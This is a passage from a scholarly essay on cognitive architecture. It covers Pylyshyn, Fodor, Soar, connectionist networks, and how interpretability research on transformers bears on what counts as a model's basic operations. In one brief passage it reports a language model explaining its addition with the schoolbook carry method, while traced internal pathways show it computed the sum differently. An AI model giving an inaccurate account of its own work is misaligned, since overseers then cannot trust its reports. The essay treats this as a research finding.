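Soar illustrates this. Its long-term memory consists of *productions*, which are rules with a condition and an action. When the contents of a temporary working memory match a production's condition, the action adds something to working memory. If the productions don't determine what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal and works on that. Once it has a result, it stores a new production that leads straight from the relevant starting conditions to the result, a process called *chunking*. The next time the same situation comes up, one production does what previously took many steps. The new production is stored in long-term memory with the others, and the mechanisms that match productions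 and create chunks don't change.

The two views disagree about someone who practises finding the fourth letter after M until Q comes to mind immediately, without going through N, O and P.

By Pylyshyn's criteria, the practised step may be a new primitive operation. It no longer has intermediate states, and we can test whether beliefs affect it by asking the person to use an alphabet without the letter O. A beginner will count N, P, Q, R and answer R. The practised person may still think of Q first and have to count to get the right answer. If so, the belief that O is missing affected the person's final answer but not the fast step.

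Newell and colleagues would say that the person has learned one more production and that the architecture hasn't changed. The production's condition contains M and the instruction to go forward four letters, and its action produces Q.

The disagreement is partly about words, since both views can predict the same answers and response times for this person. But on Pylyshyn's view, a model of the practised person should leave out N, O and P. All skills should improve in a similar way if Newell and colleagues are right that one mechanism produces them.

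As evidence for this similarity, Newell and colleagues report that the time people need for almost any task falls with practice according to a *power law*, which means that each doubling of the number of attempts reduces the time by the same proportion. If the reduction is a fifth and the first attempt takes 10 seconds, the second takes 8 seconds, the fourth 6.4 and the 1,024th about 1.1. Attempt N takes roughly 10 × N^−0.32 seconds. Newell and colleagues suggest that a regularity which holds across such different tasks may reflect the architecture, which in their view determines how people acquire skills but does not include the skills themselves.

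They do not define "fixed" as unchanging over a particular period, though they do assign time scales to parts of the system. A basic operation takes about a tenth of a second, learning a new chunk takes about two seconds, and working memory is much shorter-lived than long-term memory. But a skill that took ten years to acquire goes into long-term memory just as a newly learned address does, so on their account a structure does not belong to the architecture merely because it changes slowly.

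Newell and colleagues leave open whether childhood is an exception. They say that too little is known about development to tell whether it consists of ordinary learning or needs mechanisms of its own, perhaps only at the start of life. If such mechanisms rebuilt the architecture as a child grew, it would be fixed only from a certain age, or only within each stage of development.

### Churchland and Fodor on learning to see

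Perception raises the same problem, because people may learn to see or hear differently over time. In 1984 Fodor argued that scientists with opposing theories can usually agree on what they observe, since their theories don't affect how things look to them. The philosopher Paul Churchland disputed this in 1988, and Fodor replied the same year.

McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, explain that the dispute depends on how quickly perception changes. They call penetration synchronic if perception changes within a few seconds of someone acquiring a new belief or a new experience of what they are looking at, and diachronic if the change takes weeks or longer to appear. The definitions leave intermediate cases unclear, which did not seem to trouble either philosopher.

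Churchland pointed out that people who think theories shape perception never claimed that a new belief changes it instantly. We have to learn to see in new ways, which takes time. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists right after you measure the lines, but that doesn't show whether it would survive years of different visual experience.

He used several examples to show that perception can change, and Fodor answered each of them differently:

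- **Ambiguous figures.** People can learn to switch between two ways of seeing the same drawing. Fodor replied that they do this by looking at a different point in the drawing, not by changing their beliefs.
- **Musical training.** Trained musicians hear things in music that other people miss. Fodor replied that Churchland would have to show that learning music theory makes the difference, and not just listening to a lot of music.
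- **Inverting lenses.** People who wear lenses that turn everything upside down are disoriented at first, but within a couple of weeks they see more or less normally. When they take the lenses off, they go through the same stages again. Fodor conceded that this is diachronic penetration, but called it an exception we should expect. Our bodies change size and shape as we grow, so the brain must be able to readjust the connection between what we see and how we move.

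Fodor accepted in 1984 that experience and training might change what information a perceptual system can use. He also accepted that experience shapes the system for understanding language, since children who grow up among Norwegian speakers learn Norwegian and not Japanese. But he doubted that "just any old learning or experience" could change how we see, and he thought our innate endowment determines which kinds can.

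These concessions are more of a problem for Fodor than for Pylyshyn. To defend agreement between scientists, Fodor needs people with very different histories to see things in much the same way. Pylyshyn only needs it to be true that learning a fact doesn't change perception the way it changes beliefs. The lenses seem to support him. People presumably know from the first minute that the lenses turn the image upside down, but knowing this doesn't turn it the right way up. They get used to them only after many days of looking and moving around.

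The musical example is harder to settle. We could have two groups listen to the same music for a year and teach theory to only one of them. If both groups improved equally at hearing the notes in a chord, listening would be enough to explain the change. If only the group that learned theory improved, the theory would seem to matter, but it might have helped by directing their attention to certain notes. Pylyshyn treats a similar effect in vision as a change in attention before early vision begins. To rule out that explanation here, we would have to direct both groups' attention to the same notes.

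Another of Churchland's objections does not depend on whether perception changes. Even if everyone's visual system contains the same innate assumptions, these are still assumptions about the world, so sharing them does not make observation neutral. Fodor agreed that they introduce a bias, but argued that observation can still be neutral between the theories scientists are debating. Two astronomers who disagree about whether the Earth moves can still agree on where a planet appears in the telescope. This is a reasonable defence of scientific agreement, but it works only if people do share the assumptions.

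### The Müller-Lyer illusion across cultures

McCauley and Henrich argued that people may not share them, even in Fodor's favourite example. Their evidence came from the 1960s, when Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits organised tests of several visual illusions in 17 societies, most of them in Africa. Researchers showed people pairs of Müller-Lyer lines of different lengths and asked which was longer. They used the answers to work out how much longer the line that usually looks shorter had to be before people saw the two as equal.

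Adults in Evanston, Illinois, needed one line to be about 19 percent longer than the other before the two looked equal. San hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert needed a difference of only 1 percent. The researchers also compared children with adults in some of the societies. McCauley and Henrich concluded that what people see in roughly their first 20 years affects how strongly they experience the illusion.

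Segall and his colleagues suggested that carpentry explained the difference. People who grow up with rectangular rooms and buildings constantly see corners that look like the fins of the illusion. An inside corner of a room is usually further away than an outside corner of a building, and the visual system might learn to allow for this when judging length. People who grow up in round huts would have less chance to learn this.

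Even if this is right, it does not show that present beliefs affect vision. The San adults would see the lines as nearly equal because of what they saw growing up, not because they had learned about the illusion. Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* calls the causal link indirect because culture changes people's surroundings, which then affect their visual systems. McCauley and Henrich know of no evidence that the illusion is synchronically penetrable. Their argument challenges Fodor's claim that innate assumptions produce the same observations in everyone, but not Pylyshyn's claim that beliefs can't alter early vision.

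Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the strong cultural explanation is almost certainly false. According to that explanation, growing up in certain cultures creates the illusion, and most people in history would not have seen it.

Some of their best evidence comes from animals. Researchers trained guppies with food to swim to the longer of two lines, then showed them two equal lines with fins at the ends. The guppies tended to choose the line that looks longer to people. Control tests ruled out a preference for the fins or for whichever figure took up more space. Other researchers have found the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons. Some of these animals may have lived among carpentered corners, as the horses did in their barn, but this is a less plausible explanation for similar effects reported in flies.

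People also experience the illusion with curved fins or with no lines at all, and through senses other than sight. Statistical models based on natural scenes without buildings reproduce it too. That result alone doesn't show that the illusion is innate, since people and guppies could both learn from natural scenes. But Amir and Firestone also cite people who were blind from birth and saw the illusion after surgery gave them sight. This is better evidence that the illusion doesn't depend on visual experience. But in an earlier case described by the psychologist Richard Gregory, a man who had been blind since infancy and regained his sight about fifty years later hardly experienced such illusions.

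The older cross-cultural findings are inconsistent as well. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Toda people of India experienced the illusion less strongly than English people. But the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungle, experienced it more strongly than any other group he tested, including the English. This is the opposite of what the carpentry explanation predicts. Rivers also worried that problems of translation and interpretation might explain some of his results. Amir and Firestone find similar contradictions in later research, along with questionable methods and misreported findings.

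Their case against carpentry as the origin of the illusion is strong. Experience may still make the illusion somewhat stronger or weaker, since an illusion found in many species could vary in strength between people.

Researchers have since compared British and American city-dwellers with people in a Namibian town and in Namibian villages. They report large differences in how these groups see several other figures, and they present this as evidence against Amir and Firestone's view. One difference is in how people complete partly hidden shapes, as in the Kanizsa drawing that Pylyshyn discussed. If the findings hold up, people may partly learn how to complete such shapes, but they could still be unable to change the result by thinking about it.

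### What marks a change of operation?

Synchronic and diachronic penetration differ in how long a change takes, so the distinction can't separate changes in operations from changes in knowledge. A drug may alter someone's basic capacities within an hour, while scientists may take years to give up a theory. Pylyshyn says scientific beliefs are slow to change because many other beliefs depend on them.

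We might instead ask where the change is stored. This test works for Soar, because its designers separated the memory that holds productions from the mechanisms that use them. One learning process, chunking, adds both facts and skills to that memory, and the designers count both as knowledge. In a brain, learning may alter the same connections that carry out the processing, and then there is no separate memory to check.

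Pylyshyn's criterion is whether the change follows from the content of something the person has found out. In the alphabet task, a beginner who hears that O is missing can immediately change the answers for K, L, M and N, because counting four letters on from any of them reaches or passes O. Someone who repeats "M, Q" a thousand times may only get faster at that one answer. The effects of information and repetition are easy to distinguish in this case.

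It is much harder to tell a change in knowledge from a change in basic operations when someone learns both at once. A child who reads the word "ship" a hundred times learns how to spell it and also comes to recognise it at a glance, perhaps through changes to the same connections in the brain. Testing the child afterwards may not separate the two, because a long-held belief can be as hard to change as a habit. The same difficulty arises in any system where learning adjusts one set of connections, including a neural network whose developers fine-tune its weights. If the system behaves differently afterwards, the new behaviour may not show whether its basic operations have changed or only what it knows.

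## Where Pylyshyn's criteria place a connectionist network

All of a neural network's learning goes into the same weights, so asking where a change is stored won't locate its functional architecture. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn instead located the architecture by asking which operations work on representations. They used this question against *connectionism*, the view that minds are networks of simple units. They argued that even if the brain is such a network, the mind may have an architecture like that of a conventional computer.

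### The 1988 definition

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a level of a system cognitive if its states represent something in the world. The cognitive architecture is the set of basic operations and resources that turn some of these states into others. A connectionist therefore has to show not only that neurons form a network, but also that the network's own operations lead from one representation to the next.

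They compare the brain with the VAX, a common computer at the time. Electrically, a VAX is also a network of elements that switch at a threshold, and nearly all of it is active at once. But at the level where its states represent things, it fetches symbols from addresses and usually works through a program one step at a time. A brain could similarly be a network whose combined activity carries out the operations of a symbol processor. The network would then be an *implementation*, the means of realising the architecture.

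Fodor and Pylyshyn compare connectionist and symbol-processing, or "Classical", machines using the inference from "A and B" to "A". In a connectionist machine, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and the first excites the second. In a Classical machine, a rule produces P from any expression of the form "P and Q". The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", but the node for "A and B" does not contain the node for "A", whatever labels we give them.

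Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that minds are Classical because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Symbols with shared parts explain this, whereas a network could have a node for one thought and none for the other.

The definition also gave Fodor and Pylyshyn an answer to a popular argument about speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, and people recognise a word in well under a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. They reply that absolute speed is a fact about the implementation, which is why complexity equivalence ignores it. The argument shows that the brain can't run an ordinary serial program at one instruction per firing, but a Classical architecture can also carry out many operations at once.

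### A network for exclusive-or

Suppose a hall lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. This relation is called *exclusive-or*. We want a network that takes the switch positions as input (1 for up, 0 for down) and computes whether the lamp is on. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

A single unit can't detect when exactly one of two switches is up. If its weights are w₁ and w₂ and its threshold is t, then t must be greater than 0, because the unit has to stay off when both switches are down. It has to come on for either switch alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least t. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit wrongly comes on when both switches are up.

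Two units in a middle layer solve the problem. In network A, these units give each switch a weight of 1. The "both" unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only if both switches are up. The "at least one" unit has a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold like this makes a unit respond to either input, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The output unit also has a threshold of 0.5. It gives the "at least one" unit a weight of 1 and the "both" unit a weight of −1, so it comes on when the "at least one" unit is on and the "both" unit is off.

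Network B's middle units instead detect "only the first" and "only the second", and its output unit comes on if either of them does.

| Switches up | A: "at least one" | A: "both" | B: "only the first" | B: "only the second" | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The primitive operation in network A could be what a single unit does, what a layer does, or the whole mapping from switches to lamp.

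**A single unit.** The output unit turns states that stand for "at least one" and "both" into a state that stands for "the lamp is on", so it fits the 1988 definition. It also takes one step whatever its inputs are, so the resource test detects no loop inside it. The sum inside each middle unit equals the number of switches that are up, which looks like an intermediate representation, but no other unit can use it.

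To apply the penetrability test, we have to give the network something like a belief. We add a third input that comes on when a message arrives reporting that an electrician has reversed the wiring, so that the lamp is on when the switches match. We connect this input to both middle units with a weight of 1. We then add a third middle unit, which comes on only when all three inputs are on, and connect it to the output unit with a weight of 1. The network now gives the right answers before and after the message.

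The message changes how the lamp responds to the switches in a way that makes sense given its content. It doesn't change the units' operations, since each unit still adds its inputs and compares the sum with the same threshold. This looks like the division Pylyshyn wanted, with a penetrable process made of impenetrable parts. But the third input works like the night-setting button on a camera. The network can't combine the message with other information, such as the news that the bulb has blown, so the change isn't evidence of inference. A network this small has too few beliefs for the test to be very informative.

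**A layer.** The two middle units work at the same time, and neither uses the other's result. A modeller can therefore treat the layer as one operation that takes a single step, and neither test rules this out. The argument for treating the unit as primitive instead is economy, because one general operation, used three times with different weights, performs the network's whole computation. The weights are then like data that the operation uses, which fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of the weights as a network's only memory. If each layer's particular function is primitive, the weights are instead part of the architecture.

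The whole mapping passes the resource test because every input takes two steps, one for each layer after the input. It would pass with any number of switches, since a network for n switches can use n middle units, for "at least one", "at least two" and so on, and still finish in two steps. More switches require more units but no more time, so a resource test for networks has to count both.

The mapping is still not primitive if the middle units represent "at least one" and "both", because it then passes through intermediate representational states. But if the middle units of some trained network represent nothing, the smallest operation that begins and ends with a representation is the whole mapping. By the 1988 definition, the mapping would then be primitive and the units would be its implementation. Neither test can settle where the architecture begins in such a network until we know which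 of its states represent something.

### Smolensky's two processors

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that the numbers in a network do represent things, but things finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. He called this level *subsymbolic* and placed it between symbolic models and models of neurons.

His example is the concept of coffee. Subtracting a network's representation of a can without coffee from its representation of a can with coffee leaves a representation of coffee. Doing the same with a man with coffee and a man without would leave a different one. The first might include features of coffee grounds, for instance, and the second features of a hot drink, so no single state of the network would be *the* symbol for coffee.

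Smolensky divided the mind into two processors. The *conscious rule interpreter* follows rules that people can put into words, applying them one at a time, as when someone cooks from a recipe. The *intuitive processor* does most of the rest, including perception, fluent speech and expert skill. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) describes them as two virtual machines and compares them to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought.

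In Smolensky's view, symbolic models can describe the rule interpreter well but intuition only approximately. The interpreter runs on the same subsymbolic processes that let people understand language, much as a programming language runs on a computer. A cook uses these processes to read a step of the recipe and carry it out.

This makes it hard to say what *the* architecture of a mind is. Smolensky's proposal does not strictly contradict Pylyshyn's claim that each process has exactly one architectural level, since following a recipe and recognising a face are different processes. But a mind would then have two lists of primitive operations. "Carry out the next instruction" might be primitive for the rule interpreter, while the intuitive processor would need many finer operations to understand the word "simmer". These finer operations would also work on representations, so they too would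 belong to a cognitive level by the 1988 definition. That definition allows several cognitive levels, so Pylyshyn needs a separate argument that only one of them is the architecture.

Tasks that use both processors are harder still. Someone speaking a half-learned language may work out some verb endings by rule and produce others without thinking. Pylyshyn's tests could help separate the two. The rule-based endings should take longer when they need more rules. They should also change as soon as the speaker learns that a rule was wrong, while the fluent endings should change only with practice.

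Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that approximate symbols can't support reasoning. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" has the same meaning in both premises, not just a similar one. Smolensky could answer that people use the rule interpreter when they reason carefully, but he would still have to explain why they also draw such conclusions quickly and reliably without consulting a rule.

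### Does an implementation have to be exact?

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that if networks only implement a Classical architecture, psychologists learn nothing from them about how people think. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that "not all implementation is 'mere'". They compare psychologists to someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching people play. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing from the shapes of the pieces, but this observer can see that the pieces in the front row all look alike and infer that they probably all move the same way.

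McGrath and Russin also distinguish two senses of "implementation". In the strict sense, a theorist specifies every operation in advance, and the physical system has to match each one. In the looser sense that psychologists generally use, the theory leaves a lot open, so a network can implement it in an unexpected way and show that the theory needs revising. They accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of using the loose sense to classify networks as implementations, then the strict sense to dismiss them.

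This is a good argument for studying networks, but the looser sense is hard to reconcile with Pylyshyn's idea of an architecture. He counts a system as directly executing an algorithm only if the two match at every step. Suppose a network infers "P" from "P and Q" in 98 cases out of 100. If the two errors are random, like those of a faulty memory chip, we can reasonably say that the network implements the rule imperfectly. If it fails whenever P is surprising, its operation depends on what P means as well as on the form of the expression, so the rule is not one of its primitives.

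Another reply is that units can carry content themselves. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that Smolensky's subsymbolic states have meanings, only finer ones. By their own definition, these states are then at the cognitive level, and the weighted sums that connect them are candidates for the architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn respond that Classical theorists have long used fine features too, for example to describe speech sounds. They are right that fine features don't make a theory connectionist. But their definition of the architecture also covers the operations on those features, which in Smolensky's model are the network's weighted sums.

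Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, rejects the assumption that a mind with word-like representations must have basic operations that apply to whole words. Each "word" could consist of many smaller neural representations, and the basic operations could apply to those. He also distinguishes the "cognitive architecture" of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper, which he places at the level of algorithms, from the functional architecture of Pylyshyn's 1984 book, which lies between algorithms and hardware. This contrast seems overdrawn, because both texts describe the architecture as the basic operations and resources in a programmer's manual. But if basic operations can apply to parts of a word, we can't infer their size from the smallest meaningful unit of a thought.

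### Judging a system by its interior

Networks A and B behave identically, so we can tell which method each one uses only by looking inside them. In more complicated systems, behaviour can at least rule out some methods. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 sets of examples from small artificial languages, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The model could interpret new phrases when given a few examples, and Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

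Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the model on 100 further phrases, changing which words stood for which colours. It always answered correctly on 51 phrases and never on 25. It could learn to repeat a disc between two and eight times, as it had in training, but not once or nine times. A model with a general operation for repeating things should not fail in this way, so its behaviour alone is enough to reject the hypothesis that it has one.

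Goodale and Mascarenhas think we would need a symbolic analysis even of minds whose behaviour a list could produce perfectly. They imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, which say that a is related to a, a to b, b to a, and b to b. Each mind could store the four as a list, but the list would not explain why every mind has all four. Strong equivalence, though, requires a model to use the same method as the mind it models, and if these minds use a list, their method is lookup. A symbolic analysis might explain how each list came to be complete, perhaps because teachers constructed the sentences by a rule, but it would not describe an operation that the minds perform.

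Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, 2025) think that extensive tests on unfamiliar cases can show whether a model's operations respond to structure, but that researchers can investigate its representations only if they can inspect its architecture. They found that 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation sets used combinations of operations that had already appeared in training. The model might have memorised these combinations, so a high score on those sets is weak evidence of how it solves them.

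Dawson argues in *Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?* that researchers should open up a network before they call it non-symbolic. When he and his colleagues trained a network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, they found a production system inside it, made of the same kind of rules that Soar uses. His musical networks treated notes six semitones apart, such as C and F sharp, as the same, so they had six pitch classes instead of the twelve in ordinary music theory.

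Piccinini thinks evidence about neurons should decide what architecture the human mind has. He argues that a Classical architecture needs digits, which are states of a limited number of types that a system can reliably tell apart and string together. Because neural signals are usually graded, he concludes that the brain does not have such an architecture. But graded signals are not enough to show this, since the voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously and still function as 0s and 1s. Piccinini has to show that the brain's signals do not function as digits in a similar way.

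We can tell which method networks A and B each use by observing and disabling their middle units, but that doesn't determine what the units represent. When both switches are up, both middle units are on in A and off in B. Disabling the second middle unit makes A wrong when both switches are up, and B wrong when only the second is up. Now suppose we rewire network A so that each input comes on when its switch is *down*. With the same weights, it still gives the right answer about the lamp, because exactly one switch is down whenever exactly one is up. But the unit that used to detect "both up" now detects "both down". To know what the units represent, we also have to know what the signals are connected to, as with the Morse-code box.

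## What could count as the architecture of a trained transformer

The exclusive-or network A has only three working units, yet a unit, a layer or the whole mapping could be its basic operation. A large language model has billions of weights and more candidates for the basic operation. The table compares four of them.

| Candidate | What is fixed | What varies | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
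| (a) The layer operations | Attention, weighted sums, the simple function each unit applies, and the number and order of the layers | The weights, which count as stored data, and the context | Limits that hold for every transformer of the same design |
| (b) The trained network | All of the above, plus the weights | The context, which serves as both program and data | How one particular model responds to different texts |
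| (c) Learned circuits | Particular computations that training has built into the weights | Which circuits affect an answer, and the values that pass through them | Successes and errors that tasks have in common because they use the same circuit |
| (d) An emulated machine | The rules the model follows when it writes out steps | The contents of the steps | The number and order of the written steps, as long as the model keeps to the rules |

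One model can have all four candidate architectures at once, much as a computer has a processor and also runs a programming language. But Pylyshyn held that a process has only one cognitive architecture, at the level where the codes stand for the objects of thought. So we have to ask which of the four, if any, is at that level.

### The layer operations as a programming language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, wrote something close to a programmer's manual for transformers. Their language, RASP, works on whole sequences and starts with two of them, the tokens and their positions. It makes new sequences in two main ways:

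- An *elementwise* operation changes the value at each position separately, for example by doubling every number. This corresponds to the small network of ordinary units in each layer.
- A *select-aggregate* operation picks out, for each position, all the positions that meet some condition, and averages the values it finds there. This corresponds to attention.

To sort the numbers 7, 2 and 5, a RASP program selects the smaller numbers for each one and counts them. The counts are two for 7, zero for 2 and one for 5. If we count positions from zero, these are the numbers' places in the sorted list, so a second selection can move each number to its place. The program needs two layers because the second selection uses the result of the first. RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, since a transformer runs the same number of layers on every input.

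A description at this level explains some facts about transformers whatever their weights are. For example, other researchers had found that language models got worse when they moved the layers of ordinary units towards the beginning, and better when they moved attention there. Weiss and colleagues point out that before any attention, each position contains only its own token, so repeated elementwise operations can do little. According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which uses a restricted version of RASP, short programs correspond to functions that transformers can represent easily.

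However, RASP's elementwise operation is a doubtful primitive. Weiss and colleagues put almost no restriction on it, because a wide enough network of ordinary units can approximate practically any function. If one position held a description of a chessboard, "find the best move" could count as a single elementwise step. Pylyshyn rejects basic operations that hide such problem-solving. Taking the weighted sum and each unit's simple function as the primitives would avoid the problem, but then a program would be a list of weights that nobody could read.

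The layer operations don't determine a single manual either. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents another language, inspired by production systems such as Soar, that compiles into a transformer. A programmer could think of the same hardware as averaging over sequences or as matching rules to conditions.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that describing a model as matrix multiplication doesn't explain what it does. A complete mathematical description of a language model would be one enormous function, useless for explaining why the model gave a particular answer. They are right, but the layer operations can still count as an architecture. A list of the instructions a processor can execute doesn't explain why a spreadsheet shows a particular total either, because we also need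 to know the program. If the layer operations are the architecture, the program is in the weights, and explaining the model's answer requires working out what that program is.

### Networks with a known program

Sometimes the program is known because a person wrote it. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the sequence x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, ordinary units mark each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and attention then averages the marks. Of the 14 numbers the network has at each position, twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so anyone can look up where each variable is.

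The network carries out the written program exactly, except that Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations. If a program doubles a number and then adds one, the network may do both in a single step, so the doubled number never appears in it. This merger passes Pylyshyn's complexity test but violates his rule about intermediate states, because the program has a state that the network lacks.

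A trained transformer may solve a task differently from the RASP program written for it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each one as many layers as the RASP program for its task needed. Most of the best ones were at least 99.5 percent accurate. When the researchers removed a layer, the average accuracy of the networks that reversed a sequence dropped from 99.9 to 23.1 percent, as it should if the task takes two steps. But networks that sorted symbols were still 99 percent accurate with one layer instead of two.

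The one-layer sorters spread their attention fairly evenly over the input. This suggests that they counted how often each symbol occurred and wrote the symbols out in order, a method called bucket sort, which works well when there are few possible symbols. The RASP program correctly showed that two layers were enough for sorting, but not which method a trained network would use. When the researchers also trained transformers to copy the program's attention patterns, the networks largely did so and were over 99 percent accurate, so they were able to use the program's method.

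Even training that aims to preserve a method can change part of it. Lindner and colleagues started with a compiled sorting network and trained it to work with fewer numbers at each position. They kept the original weights frozen and adjusted only how the network's variables were mapped into the smaller space. They also penalised the network for departing from the original's results at each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original marked each place in the sorted list with a 1 in a separate slot, while the compressed network seemed to encode the place as a single number.

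The compressed network's algorithm, as described in RASP, probably hasn't changed, since the network still seems to work out each number's place and move the number there. But Pylyshyn counts the way a machine encodes its symbols as part of its architecture. By this standard, the compressed network may run the same program on a slightly different machine, even though every layer performs the same kinds of operation as before.

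### The context as a program

The second candidate treats the weights as part of the machine. This is clearly the best description of the transformer in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023). The researchers chose its weights by hand and fed its output back in as its next input. The input has separate areas for commands, memory and temporary results, and the network works through the commands as a processor does.

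In the simplest version, the machine has only one instruction. It subtracts the number in one memory cell from the number in another, stores the result in the second cell, and jumps to a different command if the result is zero or less. If the first cell contains 1 and the second contains 3, repeating the instruction creates a loop that runs three times, reducing the 3 to 0 before the machine jumps. With enough memory, a machine with only this instruction can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The network needs nine layers to carry out the instruction, however long the program is.

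Someone programming this machine would need to know about memory cells and jumps, but not about attention. The programming manual could stay the same even if the layers worked differently. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) shows that a looped network of 23 layers without attention can carry out the same instruction. Pylyshyn makes a similar point about calculators that have registers of the same size but nothing physical in common. In these networks, the architecture a programmer uses depends on the weights, and the layer operations implement it.

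Giannou and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-3 might call on similar subroutines, but they warn that their constructions have nothing in common with how real models are trained. A language model's prompt also differs from their programs in a more basic way. They can state what each command does, and it does the same thing in every program. Nobody has a list of the instructions that a trained language model accepts, and the same English sentence can have different effects depending on the text around it.

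Another difficulty is that a language model's weights contain what it has learned about the world. If all the weights belong to the architecture, then so does the information that Paris is the capital of France, which is the kind of knowledge an architecture is supposed to exclude. A defender of the second candidate can reply that the weights don't change while people use the model, but a person's memory of the capital of France may not change during an experiment either, and no one would call that memory a basic operation.

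A whole pass through the network is also not primitive if some states in the middle layers represent partial results. Finding out whether such states exist requires looking for circuits.

### Methods that training finds

Some of the best-understood circuits do *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues compared small networks that had learned modular addition. All of them represented numbers as points around circles, but they combined the points in different ways.

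Earlier researchers had found a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, in which the network adds angles. To add 9 and 5, it turns the hand five hours forward from 9 o'clock and arrives at 2. In the method they call the Pizza, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock. 11 and 3 also add up to 2 on the clock, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 1, which doubles to 2.

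On a single circle, the Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 10 and 4 on a clock, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. Even so, the strength of the signal for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which isn't the case with the Clock method. Two networks that always give the same answers can therefore differ in the strength of this signal, and the difference is evidence about their methods, as reaction times are in people.

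The method a network learned depended partly on its design. Networks that always gave the two numbers equal attention tended to learn the Pizza, while networks with ordinary attention more often learned the Clock. Small changes in the settings or the random starting weights could also change the method, and some networks ran several methods in parallel. So even when we know the layer operations and the training examples, we can't be sure which circuits a network has.

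Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, also used parallel methods to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ended in 5. An estimate of about 92 and a final 5 together give 95. The researchers traced these pathways in a simplified substitute for the model, made of parts that are easier to interpret, then checked some of their conclusions by intervening in the model itself.

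When someone asked the model how it got the answer, it produced a description of the schoolbook method, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Pylyshyn's caution about thinking aloud applies here, since people also describe steps afterwards that they never took. The model's training text presumably contained many explanations of how to add, and the model could have learned to produce one separately from learning to add. The researchers could check the model's explanation against a record of its internal computation, which psychologists can rarely do with a person.

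Wrong answers alone would not have distinguished the two methods so well. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will say 85, but so could a model whose estimate is too low. Only an answer ten too large would clearly count against a forgotten carry.

Are circuits like these part of the architecture? The step from 6 and 9 to a final 5 resembles a fact that a child might memorise from an addition table, but it is more like a general operation in that the researchers found the same component at work where nobody had written a sum, for instance when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume from its number. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, argues that neural networks have no strict division between computations that depend on particular contents and those that apply to any content. *Induction heads* are at the general end of this range.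 They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, almost regardless of what the tokens are.

Millière's point is a problem for using circuits to draw Pylyshyn's boundary. In Soar, a rule for adding 6 and 9 would be in long-term memory, and the mechanism that applies rules would be in the architecture. In a network, both are in the weights and differ only in how widely they apply. We could count a circuit as part of the architecture if it is general enough, but then the boundary would depend on a threshold we chose.

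### Machines that a model imitates

The schoolbook method may still correctly describe some of what a language model does. If the model writes out the columns one at a time, and its later passes use the digits it has written, it adds by carrying. Giannou and colleagues cite work by Hattie Zhou and others in which language models solved new addition problems after reading a description of a multi-digit method with a few examples. In such cases, the model emulates a simple adding machine. Within a single step, such as adding 6 and 9, it may still use the parallel pathways.

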